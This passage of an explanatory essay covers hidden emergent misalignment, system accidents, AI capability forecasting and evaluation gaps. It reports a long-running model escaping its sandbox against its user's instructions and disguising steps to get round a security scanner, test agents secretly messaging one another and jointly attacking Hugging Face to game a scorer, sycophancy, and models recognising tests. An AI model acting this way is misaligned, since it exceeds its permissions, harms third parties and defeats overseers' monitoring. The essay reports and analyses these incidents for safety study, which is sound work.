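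Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the repairs remove misalignment or only hide it. They tried several ways to suppress it, confirmed that each worked on the standard questions, and then reworded the questions to resemble the harmful training data. For example, they told the model to answer in Python code, or replaced a road trip with a fishing trip.

| Model and training | Cue added to the question | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
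|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations | Answer as Python code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | "Bored on a fishing trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Preparing materials for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Answer as Python code | Near 0% | 0.41% |

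The result for the educational set is notable because Betley's team had classed it as safe. The last row supports the sceptics, since extended training on good examples removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue. The first row is closer to what would happen if a company accidentally included some bad data in a large, mostly good collection, although 20% is a high proportion. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the leading models of 2026, so newer models may not give the same figures.

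Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, which had led earlier models to claim to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a certain format. During training, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained model almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without an instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time when they restored the same one. Telling it *never* to adopt an unexpected character also produced the claim in a substantial share of replies. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and only instructions very close to the original could undo it. With the innocent instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies of the model never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time,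 although they differed only in their random seed.

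## How sound parts combine into unexpected behaviour

A developer who tests a model on its own learns only part of how it will behave once it has a web browser, a folder of files, several days to work and other agents around it. Engineers met this problem long before AI. A machine can fail because of how its parts affect one another, even if every part passes inspection.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A machine with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. With 20 parts, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,555 groups of two or more in total. Doubling the parts to 40 gives 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

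In practice, most groups of parts do not interact enough to matter. On an assembly line with 20 stations, each station mainly affects the next one, so an engineer who checks the 19 neighbouring pairs has checked nearly everything. Checking is harder when distant parts of a machine affect each other and nobody has a list of which ones do.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on this difference after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, he starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, so they add alarms and backups to catch failures. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer anticipated and defeat these safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident, and also calls it "normal"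 because the structure of the system makes it inevitable, even if it is very rare.

Perrow's theory applies to systems that meet two conditions. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that failures in separate parts can affect each other in unexpected ways. A chemical plant that warms one stage with waste heat from another is complex in this sense. The second is tight coupling, meaning that the system has little slack. Steps cannot wait, their order cannot change and substitutes are scarce. According to *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), once a tightly coupled process has started, it has to finish within a certain period.

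| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Few unexpected interactions** | Assembly line | Dam |
| **Many unexpected interactions** | University | Nuclear power plant |

The parts of a university often interact in unexpected ways, but the university can find another lecturer or reverse a bad decision next term. When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but may have no way to stop the failure from spreading. At a nuclear plant, operators may neither understand the failure nor have time to work it out.

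The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any of them separately. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. According to Perrow, the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

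Scientific American's *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI* lists Chernobyl and the two lost space shuttles as cases in which small failures combined because designers did not know how all the parts worked together. Perrow does not count Chernobyl or the shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes in both. In his view, most accidents are preventable failures of single components. But he doubts that adding safeguards always helps, because, according to the publisher's summary of his *Normal Accidents*, precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident.

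The theory predicts that system accidents are inevitable but rare, without predicting how often they will happen. Both thirty years without an accident and a disaster tomorrow would fit that prediction, so an accident record can hardly refute it. The theory is more useful for identifying which systems deserve suspicion.

### Old code on a new flight path

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked without trouble on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

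The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's movements and sends the measurements to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for a short time after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown would not require 45 minutes or more of realignment. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, so it did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked.

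The failure then took five steps:

1. The alignment code tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that can hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, and the number was too big.
2. The software detected the error and shut down its processor, as the specification required.
3. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which was running the same software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier.
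4. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data, according to BTW Media, and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that the boosters tore away, which triggered its self-destruction.

Engineers had foreseen the first step in general terms. They had identified seven numbers that might not fit after conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these could not grow too large or had a wide safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and nobody checked the engineers' reasoning against that path.

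The shutdown was also deliberate. Its designers had random hardware failures in mind, and a second unit protects well against those. If each unit fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other, both will fail on about one flight in a million. But a fault in shared software that stops one unit will also stop the other. Only the combination of old code, a new flight path and an identical backup caused the loss of both units.

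This combination was new, but the Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test using simulated signals from the expected flight would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software imitations instead. Ariane 5 therefore supports the claim that sound parts can combine into an unsound system, but not Perrow's stronger claim that such accidents are inevitable. The Board advised assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

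### An agent that did not give up

An AI agent also consists of interacting parts, including the model, its instructions, its tools, the barriers around it and whatever it reads during the task. The result of each action becomes part of the input for the next, so a long task can unfold in far more ways than a short one. If an agent chooses among ten actions at every step, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three steps and 10¹⁰⁰ of a hundred. Someone could approve each of the ten actions and still not know what some of the sequences would do.

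OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model's persistence was valuable, since it had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. When the sandbox blocked it, it spent an hour finding a way out and then posted the results. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries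 cited it, including one submitted by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Each set of instructions made sense on its own. OpenAI had designed the model to persist and had foreseen that a model might try to reach the outside world, which is one reason to have a sandbox. The public post was unexpected, and it required two conflicting instructions, a weakness in the sandbox and a model that kept trying. Earlier models had not exposed the weakness because they gave up when they met a barrier.

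In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised its actions over several steps and wrote openly that it was trying to get round the scanner. OpenAI says that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour mainly because the company had designed them for models that work for shorter periods. Many of its safeguards also judged one action at a time. After pausing access, OpenAI made four changes:

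- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that its models were worse at this.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

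These results are encouraging but not very strong evidence, since OpenAI graded its own system, published no rates and used situations it already knew about. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published the account, its staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken part in an attack on another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents came from a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant each to work alone. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and some discovered they could use it to leave notes for one another.

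OpenAI invited two employees of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them, or 58%, took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

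OpenAI's design called for no communication among its 1,200 agents, which could form 719,400 pairs. Within days the agents were assigning each other work, sharing tools and signing messages to prove who had sent them. Some ruined their own chances on a task to get information for the others. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed what they did as a group.

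METR thinks most of the agents wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked more than they wanted to steal answers. Many had received tasks that, because of an unintentional fault in the test, were impossible to do in the intended way. Within hours, the agents on the board had found another way to produce the answers, but they had read the test's published description and believed the scorer would check how they got them. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

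OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but the two accounts are closer than they first appear. METR had AI agents sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the sorting agents had to choose one main motive for each, they put about 60% under the scorer and about 30% under solutions or records. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and the model that did the sorting, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

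The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Most continued anyway. METR quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its figures support the first cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board.

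OpenAI had designed the persistence, the shared service and, for other settings, training in how to collaborate through an official tool. It had also foreseen attempts to cheat and to reach the internet, but not that hundreds of agents with separate tasks would organise themselves into a joint attack. Still, the behaviour had precedents in training, where the main model had sometimes earned rewards after probing its surroundings or using improvised channels to communicate, a form of the specification gaming described earlier.

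The surroundings also mattered. For this test, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them. It later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. If that result holds up, the tendency depends on both the model and its setting, and can't be measured by testing the model alone or inspecting the setting alone.

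### A system accident or a missed warning

The Hugging Face incident clearly had interactive complexity, but its coupling was looser than a reactor's. A reactor core still needs cooling after operators shut it down, whereas OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time without damaging anything. The attack moved quickly by human standards, from the first successful intrusion on the morning of 11 July to a large part of the target's systems by the next morning, but there had been weeks in which to act.

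Agents had first left notes for each other in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led investigators to a message board and unusual network activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service. It fixed the weakness it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Incident-response leaders did not yet realise that the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

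By Perrow's strict standard, these warnings make the incident look like an avoidable failure of management. But he still counts Three Mile Island as a system accident, even though three of its four failures had happened before, because nobody had foreseen their combined effect. OpenAI's staff had likewise seen agents leave notes, probe their surroundings and cheat on tests before July. The fairest reading is probably that a serious incident of some kind was foreseeable, but the details of the joint attack were hard to predict.

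### Organisations that rarely fail

A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organisations that run complex and dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers. They asked what these "high-reliability organisations" had in common. Perrow summarises their answer as training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level.

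Perrow argues that tight coupling calls for central control, because decisions have to be fast, while complexity calls for local control, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of strange failures. He doubts that an organisation can have both. But the Berkeley researchers found that carrier crews managed both. At busy moments, authority passed from the ordinary chain of command to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing.

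The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. He found that training was often ineffective, that organisations failed to learn from accidents and that other interests took priority over safety. Perrow, who had a stake in the debate, said this counted against the high-reliability school. A supporter of that school could answer that none of the accidents set off a nuclear explosion, so both sides can cite the same record as support.

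AI developers partly meet some of the Berkeley group's conditions. OpenAI learned from experience when it turned the long-running model's failures into tests, and again when it let outsiders read more than a thousand unedited records of the Hugging Face incident. It had been slower to learn from the message boards in May and June. Systematic learning is not yet routine across the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and is asking them to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst.

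Safety was one of OpenAI's goals, since it ran the test that went wrong to help it choose safeguards. But it did not pursue that goal equally at every level. It had monitored models' written reasoning mostly in internal coding work, and much less in research tests like this one. The staff on call in June were close enough to the problem to see it, as the Berkeley researchers would recommend, but they did not recognise how serious it was.

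Developers are furthest from meeting the condition of training. An aircraft carrier's crew can practise the same landing thousands of times, with aircraft that stay in service for decades. AI companies replace their models every few months, so staff who have learned how one model behaves may have to start again with the next. OpenAI acknowledges that new behaviour by AI agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which makes it hard to rehearse a response.

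Agents also differ from the machinery that both schools studied because they can search for weaknesses to combine. Perrow says system accidents are rare because everything has to go wrong in just the right way. That is a reasonable argument about valves and pumps, whose faults combine only by coincidence. The agents in ExploitGym, however, tried one route after another for days and told the others which ones worked. A thousand agents searching this way can bring two weaknesses together much sooner than coincidence would in a chemical plant.

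## What developers can forecast and test before release

Developers cannot foresee everything training will produce, but they can forecast very accurately how well a finished language model will predict text. They measure this by the loss, which is the error that pretraining reduces, −log *p*, averaged over a large body of text.

### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls smoothly as developers use larger networks, more text and more computing power, and followed the trends over more than seven powers of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula:

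L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training. L∞ is a floor that no amount of computing power gets below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from small models. In this made-up example, the floor is 2, A is 1 and α is 0.05:

| Computing power (smallest model = 1) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.89 |
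| 100 | 0.79 | 2.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 2.63 |

Every tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss above the floor by 0.89. A developer who has trained the three smallest models can therefore calculate the last two rows before training the larger ones. The formula is empirical. Its constants come from fitting a curve to results, and they change with the experimental set-up.

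OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using any partial results from that run, and the prediction was highly accurate.

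OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's coding ability using HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a Python function. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the group it showed in detail and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method works only for problems that smaller models solve at least occasionally, because success rates of zero give no trend to extend. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

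### A task with 20 steps

Loss is an average over every kind of text, so it can fall smoothly while performance on a single task jumps. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day.

A jump can arise when a model must get every step of a long task right. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

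| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a 20-step task, improving from 80% to 90% accuracy on each step adds only about 11 percentage points to the success rate for the whole task, but improving from 90% to 99% adds 70. Someone who scored only finished tasks would see almost no progress for a long time, then a sudden improvement. Small errors in forecasting accuracy on each step also become large errors in forecasting success on the whole task. A developer who expects 97% accuracy on each step when the truth is 95% will expect the model to complete 54% of tasks instead of 36%.

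### The dispute over sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected several examples of abilities that improved abruptly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. They warned that harmful abilities might appear as abruptly, and that tests on smaller models would not reveal them.

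Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and listed dozens of examples. One was the ability to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had done no better than chance at this, and its developers had suggested that its design might be the reason, but a much larger model with a similar design later did better than chance.

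In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If a tester gives credit only for a completely correct sum, ability seems to appear suddenly. *Quanta Magazine* reported that when the three researchers gave partial credit, models got gradually more digits right as they grew larger. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

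Wei's team had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could make steady gains look like a jump. On six of their tasks, a model's loss on the correct answer improved while its accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model picks a label and has no long answer to get partly right. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found abilities that appeared only once loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with a continuous metric. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

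Testers who track a model's accuracy on each step of a task can see earlier that it is getting close to completing the whole task, but only if they think to measure those steps. The earlier warning does not make a sudden jump in completed tasks harmless. If the task is breaking into a computer network, almost all the damage still comes from the completed attempts.

### How reliable task forecasts are now

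Later studies have measured how often forecasts succeed rather than whether jumps in performance are real, and their results differ widely. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, it got worse, went up and down, jumped, or followed no clear trend.

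They also found that small changes to an experiment could alter the trend. Two research groups had trained models on the same text and tested them on the same common-sense questions. One group's scores rose and fell as the models improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argued that forecasts of task scores are better than their reputation. They ran 130 training experiments and fitted a curve to the logarithm of accuracy:

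−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

The 20-step task suggests why the logarithm helps. If success on the whole task is *p*²⁰, then −log(*p*²⁰) is 20 × (−log *p*). If the negative logarithm improves smoothly for a single step, it also improves smoothly for the whole task, even though the plain percentage appears to jump.

Krajewski and colleagues then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as any model used to fit the curve. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

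These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Apple team used a consistent training recipe, whereas Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on other people's experiments. The team also fitted its curves only to results at least 5 points above chance, which excludes the flat stretch before a jump. Its extrapolation was short, at 6.7 times, compared with the thousandfold one that OpenAI made for GPT-4's programming scores. The Apple results show that developers can forecast a score well when a model already has some of the ability and only scale changes.

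Some failed forecasts may also result from careless experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models and varied their hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the size of each adjustment. When they tried only 4 combinations at each model size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning can make a regular trend look like noise. Even with good tuning, small errors grow as researchers extend the curve to larger models.

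Developers also keep improving their methods, which can make an old forecast too low. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they used earlier models to estimate a ceiling that 98% of models built with a given amount of computing power would not score above. They then checked it against later models. On four benchmarks, the share of later models under the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the ceiling, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated what the same computing power could achieve.

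These forecasts cover only abilities that somebody decided to measure. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a language model accepts any input, so whole areas of ability can go unnoticed until someone tries them. The developers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject. Behavior is harder to forecast than ability for the same reason. Experts did not expect emergent misalignment, for example, so they had no earlier measurements of it to extrapolate from.

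### What a clean record leaves open

Once a model exists, developers can test its conduct directly. Suppose testers send it *n* requests and see no harmful reply. A rule of thumb called the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that this record leaves plausible:

1. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* replies are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible rate is the one at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
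3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At 10 million requests a day, that would mean up to 3,000 daily failures.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10 million daily requests |
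|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The figure of 3,000 failures a day is an upper limit, not a prediction, since the true number may be zero. To lower the plausible maximum to one failure a day, testers would need to run 30 million tests without a failure, which is as many requests as the service handles in three days. Whether 3,000 failures a day matter depends on what they are, since a company may accept that many clumsy jokes but not that many sets of instructions for a nerve agent.

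The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 10,000. A person or program must also recognise failures when they occur.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Testers can learn more from the same number of requests if they record how close each one came to producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a method on this idea. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a request that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 usually looks perfectly safe to a tester who tries it once. They call the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

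1. Take a sample of requests, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Convert each of these to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the worst one in 100,000.

The straight line implies that −log *p* for the worst request shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. In this made-up example the factor is 0.75, and the testers have seen only the first two rows:

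| Number of requests | −ln *p* for the worst request | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

A thousand single tests would very probably have found nothing here, but developers can forecast from the trend that some request among a million will succeed about once in every 20 attempts.

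To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests as the test and tens of thousands of others to represent real use. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of judging whole replies. They tested several Claude models from 2024.

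The forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more. Most of these errors were in very small probabilities, and the average difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was less than 2 percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests. Fewer underestimates make the method safer, because a developer who underestimates the risk may release a dangerous model.

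They also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a large number would be harmful, which can be high even if each request is very unlikely to produce one. For example, if each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in 500,000 requests is over 99%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 requests were wrong by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20.

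Jones and colleagues got better results when forecasting misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions under each. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in an open-ended situation.

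They tested the method only up to about a thousand times the size of the original sample, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would mean generating billions of requests. They also drew the test and the simulated use from the same source, but in practice attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to measure small elicitation probabilities more accurately, which could improve the inputs to such a forecast but would not help if the requests changed.

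### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can forecast how often a behaviour will occur only after someone has decided to look for it. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI did not catch the problem before release because it had no release test for sycophancy (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

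OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

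Before release, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks:

| Check | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide | No obstacle to release |
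| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

The testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of this was yet part of the release process. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

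The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A small test designed to detect sycophancy would probably have caught this, because the behaviour was common enough for the problem to be clear within two days. Running more of the existing tests would not have prevented it. The A/B test was particularly poor protection because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so training on their approval made the model more agreeable, and a test based on their approval counted this as an improvement.

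OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. It also admitted that its evaluations will not catch everything. In 2026, tests designed for shorter tasks also missed the ways its long-running model got round restrictions.

### Planting a flaw for testers to find

To check whether testers would notice a problem they had not thought of, researchers can train a model to have a known flaw, such as a hidden objective, and have other people try to find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work on models with hidden objectives, behaviours or knowledge, and on deceptive behaviour that survives safety training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025)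 applies the idea to models that deliberately underperform on tests.

The chance of finding a flaw should depend heavily on what the searchers can inspect. People with the training data can search it for the examples that caused the flaw, while people who can only chat with the model have to think of a question that exposes it. A planted flaw is also in one respect easier to look for than a natural one, because the searchers usually know that it exists. A company auditing its own product doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find, so it has to decide when to stop looking.

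### Models that recognise tests

Many models can tell when they are being tested, so a model may not behave the same way after release as it did in testing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that Claude 3 Opus, during a test of whether it could find information in a long text, remarked without prompting that it was probably being tested. When researchers showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 transcripts of alignment tests, it often worked out exactly what the tests were for.

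Newer models recognise tests more often but may say so less. The UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. These are the results, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports them:

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned being tested without prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
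| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Recognition of tests more than tripled between these models, but a developer who only searched transcripts for remarks about testing would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six models. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the network contains information that helps distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but not that this information affects what the model does. For example, a network could register that test questions are often neater than real ones without behaving any differently.

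Some experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested sometimes affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who inserted thoughts about being tested into a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and found that this changed how often the model acted covertly. It also cites evidence that models which mention being tested often behave more safely.

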